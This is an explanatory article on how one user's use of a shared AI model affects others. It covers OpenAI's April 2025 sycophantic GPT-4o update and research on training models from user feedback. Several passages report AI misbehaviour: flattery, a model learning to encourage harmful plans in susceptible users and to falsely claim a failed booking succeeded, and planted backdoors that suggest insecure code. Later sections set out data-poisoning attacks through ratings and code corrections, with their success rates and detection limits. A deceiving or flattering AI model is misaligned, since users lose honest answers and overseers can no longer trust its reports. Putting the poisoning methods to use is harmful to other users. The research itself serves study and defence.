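# How one person's use of a shared AI model affects its other users

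## What users of one model share and what an externality is

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers many people at the same time. Each person sees a private conversation, but they all use a shared model, meaning one deployed system with its weights, instructions, safeguards and servers. They also share a provider, the company that trains the model, runs it and sets its rules. What some people do with the model can therefore change what others get. Ratings from some users can shape the next version, misuse can lead the provider to add a restriction, and heavy use can slow the service down.

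A spillover is any effect, good or bad, that one person's use of a shared model has on another user. Economists have argued about spillovers between strangers for a century, mostly using factory smoke, crowded roads and beekeepers as examples. They call a spillover an externality only when nobody pays for it. Whether a complaint about a chatbot describes an externality depends on how the shared system works and exactly how the term is defined.

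### The layers of a deployed model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. People who use the same version of a model normally use copies of the same weights, and talking to the model does not change them. A conversation or a rating affects the weights people use only if the provider stores it, selects it, trains on it, tests the result and releases a new version, which usually takes weeks or months. One person's contribution is a tiny part of the total, but many people whose contributions favor the same change can alter the weights a good deal.

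On top of the weights come the system instructions, a text that the provider puts in front of every conversation to set the model's tone and limits. No user can edit the shared copy. The provider's staff can, within minutes or hours and without any retraining, and they may do so because of something users have been doing. (Businesses that build their own products on the model add instructions of their own, which reach only their own customers.)

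Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that check each request or answer in a fraction of a second and block those they classify as harmful. What they block depends on their training examples and on a threshold the provider sets. If one user finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, the provider can tighten the threshold the same day or retrain the classifier over days or weeks. A tighter threshold also produces more false positives, harmless requests blocked by mistake, and these can come from people who have never heard of the jailbreak. One user can affect others most through these classifiers, because a single working jailbreak may be reason enough for the provider to change what is blocked for everyone.

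Many services also have a router, a program that decides which of several models answers a request. It might send an easy question to a small, fast model and a hard question to a larger, slower one. If the router accounts for system load, a rush of requests from other people can, within seconds, cause it to send someone's question to a smaller model. The routing rules change more slowly, when the provider rewrites them or retrains the router on records of how people use the service.

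One person's use affects others fastest through the servers, the computers that run all of this. Servers commonly process several users' requests together in a batch, so one person's long request can delay another's by some milliseconds, and a surge at a busy hour can add seconds or make requests fail. This is congestion, the loss of speed or access that users cause one another when capacity runs short. Unlike these delays, a change to the weights, the instructions or the classifiers always requires a decision by someone at the provider, which complicates any claim that "other users" caused it.

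A user's settings, saved memories and past conversations affect only that user's answers, unless the provider collects them for training.

### What counts as an externality

The most useful definition for this purpose comes from James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine, two American economists, in their 1962 article *Externality*. The economics blog Knowledge Problem explains their method: they start from one person's utility function, the rule that links how well off she is to the things that affect her, and an externality is present when somebody else's activity is one of those things. In symbols, person A's benefit is

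u_A = u_A(x₁, …, x_m ; y)

where the x's are the things A buys or does herself and y is something B does. If more y makes A worse off, y is an external cost, and if it makes her better off, an external benefit. The semicolon is a convention of the period. As Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, describes it, economists put the things people pay for on its left and the unpriced things on its right.

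An effect must be unpriced to count as an externality, because nearly everybody in an economy depends on somebody else. Lagueux gives the example of a baker, whose customers depend on his work but pay him for it, so nothing in the relationship is external to the market. A factory creates an externality when it switches to a cheaper grade of coal and covers the neighbours' houses with soot. The neighbours have no part in the sale of the factory's goods, and nobody compensates them.

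With a shared model, the obvious market is between each user and the provider. A subscriber pays a fee and gets answers. She has no contract with the other subscribers, and a flat monthly fee does not change if her ratings make the next version better or worse for them. Most of the effects users have on one another are therefore externalities. Congestion is a partial exception where people pay by the amount they use.

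Even a service that requires a login can produce externalities. *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities* (Baltzly 2024) separates externalities from public goods, two ideas that people often confuse. A public good, such as clean air, is one that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. Externalities are the side effects of making, trading or using goods, and they can be limited to a few people. In Baltzly's example, three households share a private road behind a gate. One pays another to pave it, and the third gets a smooth road for free. The third household receives an externality even though the gate keeps everyone else out. A chatbot resembles the gated road because the provider can close any account, and the weights do not wear out with use, though the servers do fill up.

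Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, points out that the formal definition leaves open whether the effect has to be unintended. The economist Kenneth Arrow treated an externality as a missing market, an effect on someone's welfare that has no price, which covers deliberate harm as well as accidents. Others, including E. J. Mishan, wanted to reserve the word for accidental side effects. The difference matters for chatbots because a model can be altered by an innocent thumbs-up or by a deliberate campaign to corrupt its training data. The broad definition fits better here because other users get the same altered model either way. An externality in this report is therefore a spillover that the person causing it neither pays for nor is paid for, whatever they intended.

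Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an observed externality is "not a prima facie case for intervention". They called an externality "Pareto-relevant" only if someone could change the activity so that the affected person gains and the acting person does not lose, a test quoted in Marciano (2010), *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities*. Knowledge Problem gives the example of a keen gardener whose front garden pleases the whole street. A neighbour who values the view offers her $20. If the money leads her to plant more flowers, a possible gain had gone unused and the externality was relevant. If she has already planted all she wants to and $20 changes nothing, the payment only moves money between them. The neighbour can still enjoy the view for free, and there is nothing to fix.

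Buchanan had used the word "spillover" ten years earlier, in a 1952 article on highway pricing. According to Marciano, he argued that each extra car lowers the quality of the service for every driver, and that the right price for using the road includes that cost. Buchanan was confident that people would often settle such matters among themselves, but by 1965 he had limited this claim to small groups. People in a small group can see that their conduct affects the others and may agree to bargain, while people in a large group have reason to ignore their effect on others.

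The users of a shared model are a very large group, so small harms to each of them can add up. As an invented example, suppose one careless rating, through its small effect on training, costs every other user a ten-thousandth of a cent. That is too little for anyone to notice or complain about, but across 100 million other users it comes to $100, far more than most people would pay to click a rating button.

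### Effects through prices

A pecuniary effect reaches other people only by changing what they pay or what their property is worth. Harold Demsetz, an economist whose 1964 article Lagueux discusses, compared such an effect with the soot damage. In his example, the same factory, with the same new furnace, drives a nearby competitor out of business, so demand for housing in the area drops and the neighbours' houses lose value. The owners may lose exactly as much as they did from the soot, yet few people think the factory owes them anything.

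Jacob Viner distinguished the two kinds of effect in 1931, and Scitovsky returned to the distinction in *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954). Economists usually set pecuniary effects aside because, as Berta explains, they work inside the price system and do not by themselves make the overall outcome inefficient. When a price rises, the seller gains what the buyer loses, but soot on a homeowner's wall benefits no one except to the extent that dirty coal was cheaper. This reasoning assumes perfectly competitive markets with many sellers. A handful of companies provide the leading chatbots, so for them it is a good starting point but not conclusive.

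New subscribers to a chatbot impose an externality on existing subscribers when they slow its answers while the fee stays the same. If they instead push up the cost of computing and the provider raises its fee, existing subscribers suffer a pecuniary effect rather than an externality.

Demsetz himself drew the opposite lesson from his example, holding that "there exist no qualitative differences" between the two cases. In his view, soot goes unpriced only because contracts about smoke would cost more to write and enforce than they are worth. Carl Dahlman went further in 1979, arguing that if the cost of bargaining counts like any other cost, then an externality that people have not bargained away was not worth removing, and the concept serves no purpose. Lagueux compares this with deciding not to buy a Ferrari because it costs too much to make, which nobody calls a market failure.

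The argument is weaker for a shared model than for a smoky town. Users cannot bargain with one another, but the provider already has an agreement with each of them and can change a rule for all of them at once, often cheaply. A better arrangement may therefore still exist, even though bargaining among users would be hopeless. The provider may also have its own reasons to find one, since it loses subscribers if some users spoil the service for others. On a related point, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that many "network externalities", the effects that users of a technology have on one another by joining the same network, are only pecuniary. They also argue that markets have already internalised others, which means that somebody in the market bears the cost or collects the benefit and so takes account of it.

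### Costs people impose on themselves

An internality is a harm that a person does to herself against her own interest. Someone who means to go to bed at eleven but watches videos until two and regrets it in the morning has imposed one on herself. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles divide the possible costs of AI into externalities and internalities. They credit the term "internality" to Richard Herrnstein and colleagues, who introduced it in 1993, and list its usual causes as misinformation, weak self-control, biased judgement and plans that people make and then abandon.

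A harm to oneself is an internality only if one fails to take it into account. In the main version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, buyers of an AI product know that it may manipulate them into bad decisions, and they buy it only if it is still worth the price after subtracting the expected damage. They act against their own interest only in a later version, where they overlook the damage. A user who enjoys a flattering chatbot and makes worse decisions because of it may be overlooking the damage too. If the flattery comes from other people's ratings, she is affected by an externality as well as an internality.

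### Notation for the four routes

Guerreiro and colleagues' model also offers a precedent for writing this down formally. In it, each household's well-being is its income minus the expected harm from other people's use of the AI. A household that buys the AI also gains its value, minus the price and the expected harm to itself from using it. The harm from other people's use grows in proportion to the number of users, and a household cannot avoid it by not buying. The model leaves out any change that use makes to the AI itself. Once released, the product is the same for everyone, however they behave.

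With shared models that change is the main interest, so the following notation, which is this reference's own, makes room for it. User *i*'s benefit is

u_i(a_i, θ, p, q, w)

- *a_i* is *i*'s own use of the model.
- *θ* (theta) stands for the weights.
- *p* is the policy: the instructions, the safeguards, the routing rules and the terms on which people get access.
- *q* is the quality of service that the servers deliver, such as speed and reliability.
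- *w* is the state of the world outside the model, for instance how far an employer still trusts a well-written job application.

The notation has no symbol for the subscription price, so an effect that comes only through the price does not count as this kind of spillover. An internality involves only *a_i*.

Another user, *j*, cannot touch *a_i*. But *j*'s use can move any of the other four, and each gives a route, the path that a spillover takes. Training runs through *θ*, usage policy through *p*, infrastructure through *q* and the outside world through *w*. For small changes the total effect of *j*'s use on *i* is the sum of four products:

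∂u_i/∂a_j = (∂u_i/∂θ)(∂θ/∂a_j) + (∂u_i/∂p)(∂p/∂a_j) + (∂u_i/∂q)(∂q/∂a_j) + (∂u_i/∂w)(∂w/∂a_j)

In each product, the first factor is how much *i* cares about a change, and the second is how far *j*'s use causes it. If either factor is zero, *j*'s use doesn't affect *i* through that change. Policies tend to change in jumps, as when a provider switches a feature off. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between *i*'s benefit with and without *j*'s conduct.

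That comparison is hard to make because it requires knowing what the provider would have done if *j* had behaved differently, which outsiders can rarely observe for *θ* and *p*. It is somewhat easier for *q*, since a slow answer at a busy hour has an obvious explanation.

The second factor also excludes a large class of complaints that are not about spillovers, such as complaints about a default, which is how the model behaves for a user who has not asked for anything different. Suppose a provider decides before launch that the model will attach a warning to every answer about medicines, and a nurse who uses it all day finds the warnings tiresome. She may well be right about them, but no other user's conduct caused them, so *∂p/∂a_j* is zero for every *j*, and she is objecting to the provider's judgement. Baltzly warns against calling every effect that one person has on a bystander an externality,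 because people then apply taxes and compulsion to matters that need neither. In the nurse's case, there is no other user whose conduct could be taxed. If the provider had instead added the same warnings after some users came to harm by following the model's advice, the nurse's experience would be the same, but other people's use would be part of the cause.

The cases follow the routes in order, from training through usage policy and infrastructure to the outside world. The last case, the withdrawal of an older ChatGPT model called GPT-4o, concerns how much a person loses when too few others share her taste.

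## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear when they need a correction. OpenAI said one likely cause was that it had trained the model to raise a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and the change also affected users who had never clicked either button.

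### How OpenAI updates a chat model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the launch, gives the fullest description of the process. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned to predict text. It first trains this model on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

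Each score combines several reward signals. These may measure whether an answer is correct, safe, or helpful, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff choose the signals and decide how much each one counts.

An update usually bundles many small changes that staff have tested separately. They run the combined model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experienced employees also talk to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new model while others keep the old one, and staff compare the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side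 choices and usage. None of the launch checks in April 2025 specifically measured sycophancy.

### From launch to rollback

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the added signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased sycophancy further.

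The offline evaluations looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the other results were favourable, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

User ratings therefore helped to train the update and then counted in its favour in the A/B test. If people tend to approve of flattery in the moment, a model trained to earn their approval will do well in a test that measures it. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery, and a larger one would have had the same weakness.

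OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's relationship with the chatbot changes over time.

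### How the mix of rewards decides the answer

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to its reward signals. An invented example shows why they matter. Suppose that someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the signal built from ratings. The flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings carry a share *s* of the total weight, the combined scores are

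candid: 0.7(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.7 − 0.3s

flattering: 0.5(1 − s) + 0.8s = 0.5 + 0.3s

The two are equal when *s* is one third.

| Share of weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

When user ratings make up more than one third of the total weight, training favours flattery, even if the primary signal still carries most of the weight. A provider can pass this threshold without changing the primary signal. For example, adding a ratings signal with a weight of 0.6 to a primary signal with a weight of 1 makes ratings 37.5 percent of the total. The resulting model gives the flattering answer to everyone who asks this sort of question, including people who have never rated anything.

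Training does not simply pick the winner, however. It shifts the odds between answers, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the standard idealised version of this training, the new probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^{β r(x, y)}

where π_base is the probability before training, *r* is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. To continue the invented example, suppose that the model gave the flattering answer 20 percent of the time before training, and that β is 50. With ratings at 0.4 of the weight, the flattering answer leads by only 0.04, but its share rises to about 65 percent. With ratings at 0.2 it trails by 0.08, and its share falls to about half a percent.

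Shapira and colleagues also show that training has little to amplify if the model already gives nearly the same answer every time. Under light training pressure, sycophancy grows only if agreeing with a mistaken user earns a higher average reward than correcting one. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

### What models learn from a few people's ratings

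Meta tested training on user feedback in its chatbot, Meta AI, and published the reward weights and results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The feedback was the heart emoji that people can attach to one of the chatbot's messages, which only about 0.1 percent of messages get. The researchers trained a model on a million labelled examples to predict which answers would earn a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

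The version with the lower weight on hearts earned 9.7 percent more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with the higher weight earned 28 percent more. A model trained on expert judgements gave them average helpfulness scores that were 4 and 16 percent lower, respectively. Both became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 percent of responses from the version with no weight on hearts and in 2.8 percent from the version with the higher weight, which in one case kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

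A 28 percent rise sounds large, but on a base of 0.1 percent it means going from 100 hearts to 128 per 100,000 messages. Everyone assigned to that version got a chirpier and less helpful chatbot in return for those 28 extra hearts. The raters were also unrepresentative. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations and personal writing, so people who wanted companionship helped to set the tone for people who wanted something else. (Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so its weights can't be compared directly with the one-third threshold above.)

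An earlier experiment suggests that training a model on user ratings can also cause harm that most users never see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings, including therapy-style conversations and travel booking. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with the highest and lowest ratings.

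Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the simulated users wanted support for things like drug use or violence and approved when they got it, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, the tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible in this way, giving them backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, but behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In a shared model, such training would harm people who resemble the susceptible raters, including people who have never rated anything. An A/B test that averages over all users would barely show the problem.

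Two remedies did not work well. Adding safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, changed little in the therapy setting. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training.

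No real person took part in this experiment, and the model was tiny by 2026 standards. Larger models of up to 27 billion weights also learned harmful behaviour when all users were susceptible. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can produce targeted harm, but not that they have done so in a commercial chatbot. Meta's later test on real people found excessive cheerfulness and unnecessary goodbyes in the model's replies, but most of its measures were averages that would have hidden harm to a small group.

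Human raters may also have influenced chatbots' vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) asked why models overuse words like "delve" and "intricate". They took the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue each one, one version from before training on human feedback and one from after. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later one's.

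To test whether human raters prefer overused words, researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings that remained after exclusions for inattention, they chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

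The result supports the idea that slight preferences among raters can become conspicuous habits in a model. It doesn't explain every word, since raters chose the wordier version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced". The two Llama versions also differed in ways other than their exposure to human feedback. And companies pay these raters for their opinions, unlike the ChatGPT users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the raters' effect on other people's answers is only a close analogy for a spillover between users.

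### Were the ratings to blame?

One reply is that the users did nothing wrong. They clicked thumbs-up when they liked an answer, and OpenAI chose to treat those clicks as a measure of quality. The company largely accepts this and says it is responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a broader case against blaming raters. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using each of three tests. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They conclude that developers' choices of training data matter more than raters' tastes.

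These findings are less relevant to the April update than they may seem, because Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy first comes from, while OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one. A model can learn most of its sycophancy early in training and still become noticeably more sycophantic when someone changes the reward. Some of the study's supervised fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so raters may have had an earlier influence that the study could not detect.

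Researchers also disagree about the early stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) covers 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, but the tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects mostly appeared only in later training. Yang and colleagues found much the same behaviour in their base models, at rates between 59 and 78 percent. Base models often produce malformed replies in conversation, which makes both results hard to interpret.

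Whether people prefer flattery seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements. For each, it subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in paid workers' choices, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a collection designed to represent diverse values across five countries.

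The Chatbot Arena votes come from ordinary users, so they are probably the closest match to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In those votes, the margin rose to 23.4 points when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. In the five-country collection it was slightly negative, meaning raters leaned toward the less agreeable answer. Asking people what they like therefore doesn't always reward flattery. With different raters or a different question, the signal behind the April update could have discouraged it.

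OpenAI did not say which users had given the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how many ratings it used or exactly what its primary signal measured. It also did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some reason to take memory seriously, since placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But flattery that comes from a person's own profile isn't an effect of other people's use.

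The reply is right about responsibility, but it doesn't make the spillover disappear. In the invented example, the flattering answer loses if the provider puts a fifth of the weight on ratings, and it also loses at any weight if the raters prefer candour. The ratings and the provider's choice are both needed. But only the provider can correct the mix, since a user clicking a thumb knows nothing about it. (People could also skew the ratings on purpose, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone did.)

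### The benefits of ratings, and their use since

Ratings also improve a model for users who never rate its answers. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An unpaid user who marks a bad answer may save thousands of other users from the same mistake.

Meta also used ordinary people's reactions because paid experts working from written guidelines may not want what most users want. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together. New users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up were also more likely to still be using Meta AI a week or two later, and those who gave more thumbs-down were less likely to. The researchers thought the lower weight on hearts struck a healthy balance because it increased hearts with a small loss of helpfulness. But a count of hearts doesn't show whether people who never leave one were better off, and the drop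 in the helpfulness score suggests that some were not. Dropping ratings altogether would throw away useful information, so the practical problem is how much weight to give them and what to check them against.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and consider personality problems a reason to block a launch. It promised a choice of default personalities because, it said, "a single default can't capture every preference". Protests over the later removal of GPT-4o showed that some people do want a warmer chatbot.

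Training one of ChatGPT's personalities also changed answers given without it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI traced the increase to its "Nerdy" personality, whose training reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. According to Eastern Eye's *What caused ChatGPT to start using goblin references in its responses?*, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them.

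The episode confirms that in 2026 a reward meant for a small share of conversations could still affect everyone else's. It gives little evidence of how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now count, because the reward was based on OpenAI's idea of a nerdy style rather than on anyone's ratings. OpenAI retired the nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they had to add an instruction to OpenAI's coding tool telling the model not to mention goblins unless they were relevant.

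## One user's ratings and conversations in everyone's model

The people who clicked thumbs-up before ChatGPT's April 2025 update were presumably showing what they liked, but someone could click the same button to try to make a model tell other people something false. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM, 2025) tested this, assuming an attacker with an ordinary account who can only type prompts and rate the answers. A few hundred of the attacker's ratings, mixed into the training data, made a small model much more likely to favour false claims over true ones.

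There were reasons to think this could not happen. Thousands of other people's ratings should outweigh one person's, and users can rate only what the model itself has written. Earlier research had also suggested that training on ratings changes a model's tone and how readily it refuses requests, but not its knowledge.

### How a rating can teach a fact

Ratings become a reward in several ways. Hilel and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns directly from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated answer it computes a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

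loss = 1 − σ( f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀(x)] ), where r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The quantity *r* measures how much more likely the model is to give this answer than it was before training. The model's average drift from its starting point is z₀, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

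If β is 0.1, as in the experiments, and z₀ is zero, doubling the probability of an upvoted answer lowers its loss from 0.50 to about 0.48, while doubling the probability of a downvoted answer raises its loss to about 0.52. Training therefore makes upvoted text more likely and downvoted text less likely, whatever the text is about.

The formula applies to facts as well as style. If an upvoted answer states that a "wag" is an animal in the African jungle, training makes the model more likely to repeat that statement. Because the same weights produce the answers to related prompts, the model also becomes somewhat more likely to say this when somebody else asks what a wag is. Users can't write the model's answers themselves, but they can often get it to write a falsehood by asking for one.

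### What the experiments found

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on a mixture of hostile and ordinary ratings. They then asked it which of two statements was correct and recorded how often it gave the false one the higher probability.

| False content | Ordinary ratings | Hostile ratings | Chose it without the attack | Chose it after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
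| Invented animals | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| Financial news | 2,000 | 1,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | 10,000 | 1,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The news items included a 9 percent one-day fall in the S&P 500 and the cancellation of the iPhone 17. The insecure code skipped the check that a server is genuine, which would let a third party intercept data sent to a cryptocurrency exchange. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 percent, so a provider that ran only such tests before launch would not have noticed the problem.

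For comparison, the researchers also put the false answers about invented animals directly into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. The model then chose those answers 97 percent of the time. The attack was weaker when limited to prompts and ratings, but still effective.

The percentages can sound worse than they are. A model that picked at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time, so 51 percent means the model no longer favored the normal answer, and 65 percent is a moderate lean toward the false one. A model is also more likely to pick a falsehood from a pair than to produce one in a free answer. In a later version of the paper, the model answered freely and GPT-4o judged the results. The effects were much weaker, except for the insecure code.

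The experiments used no live service or real accounts. The researchers generated the hostile ratings themselves, and the claim that a single user could carry out the attack rests on the idea that one person could plausibly cast a few hundred votes. Hostile ratings made up 9 to 40 percent of the data in the runs listed above. If a service trained on a million ratings, at least 90,000 would have to be hostile to reach 9 percent.

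Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack, but those ratings came from a public collection on unrelated subjects, and Zephyr had already been trained on it. On a real service, many people ask about the S&P 500, and some of them would mark down a false answer. Fewer people ask about a small company or a local official, so fewer would probably mark down false claims about them.

Hilel and colleagues contacted the major providers before publishing and accept that private filters may already block the attack. A provider could, for instance, discard ratings of answers that the prompt dictated, or limit how many ratings from one account enter training. Either rule would have removed much of the hostile data in these experiments, although someone with many accounts could get around the limit.

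### Corrections to code

Far fewer hostile examples can be enough when users supply more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied coding assistants that learn from their users' corrections. When a programmer rewrites a suggestion, the provider may store the new version and train on it, so an attacker can write training text directly.

The researchers extended Fauxpilot, an open-source assistant, so that it retrained on feedback in five rounds. Its model had 350 million weights, and they used public code in place of real users' corrections. They aimed to plant backdoors, hidden rules that make the model suggest the attacker's code whenever another programmer's work contains a certain phrase. One backdoor made the model suggest an outdated and insecure connection protocol, another an advertisement, and the third a package with a misspelled name, which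 an attacker could fill with malicious code.

With nine hostile samples among 85,082, the three backdoors worked in 69, 21 and 29 percent of attempts. When hostile samples made up 1 percent of the data, each worked in more than 99 percent of attempts. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 10 accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data, if everyone contributes equally.

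Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Those planted at the lowest rate had disappeared after four more rounds. Of the three planted at the 1 percent rate, two still worked more than 90 percent of the time and the third worked 31 percent of the time. An attacker could restore the backdoors by repeating the injection.

A second experiment did not change the model's weights. Jigsaw, another coding tool, keeps a library of past corrections and shows the model the closest matches to each new request. Sun and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-3.5 and submitted 94 malicious corrections, of which 88 passed its checks. The model then produced what the attacker wanted for between 0.6 and 8.8 percent of other users' requests, depending on the instruction and the search method. A correction in a library like this can reach other users without a new version of the model.

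Sun and colleagues attacked only their own versions of these tools, which used models that are small or old by 2026 standards. Both experiments also gave the attacker more control than a chatbot's rating buttons do. So the nine samples show how little data it can take to teach a model a narrow, hidden rule, but they don't contradict the much larger numbers in the Zephyr experiments.

### Why a malicious user is hard to spot

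Sun and colleagues tested three published methods for finding hostile samples. The one that caught the most removed at most 55 percent of them. Only about one in a thousand of the items it flagged was hostile, and when run on clean data it discarded 46 percent of the material. Another method discarded only 2 percent of clean data but caught at most about 3 percent of the hostile samples.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) offers a general reason for results like these, which is that honest users differ widely. If several people complete the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is", one might write Roger Federer, another Serena Williams and another Rafael Nadal. An unusual contribution is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and a malicious user can look much like an honest one with uncommon opinions.

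Small samples add to the problem. Suppose that a user contributes *m* examples to a model with *d* weights. Training turns those examples into a direction in which to move all the weights. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' simplified calculation, this direction typically misses the one that unlimited data from the same user would give by about

σ√(d / m)

where σ is now the random variation that a single example causes in each weight. For 200 examples and 7 billion weights, the distance is about 5,900σ, and the user would have to supply four times as many examples to halve it. Even people who agree with one another would appear far apart, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to hide.

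They conclude that a provider can't have both very high accuracy and strong guarantees against poisoning, because a method that ignores unusual data will also ignore data from honest people with unusual needs. But a provider that can't guarantee protection against every attack may still be able to stop most of them, especially if it uses information beyond the text. Sun and colleagues suggest starting with feedback from verified accounts and checking everyone else's against it.

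Privacy rules can make it harder to detect when many ratings come from one person. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects the person who gave the rating, but unless Anthropic screens accounts first, it also makes 200 ratings from one person harder to distinguish from one rating each by 200 people.

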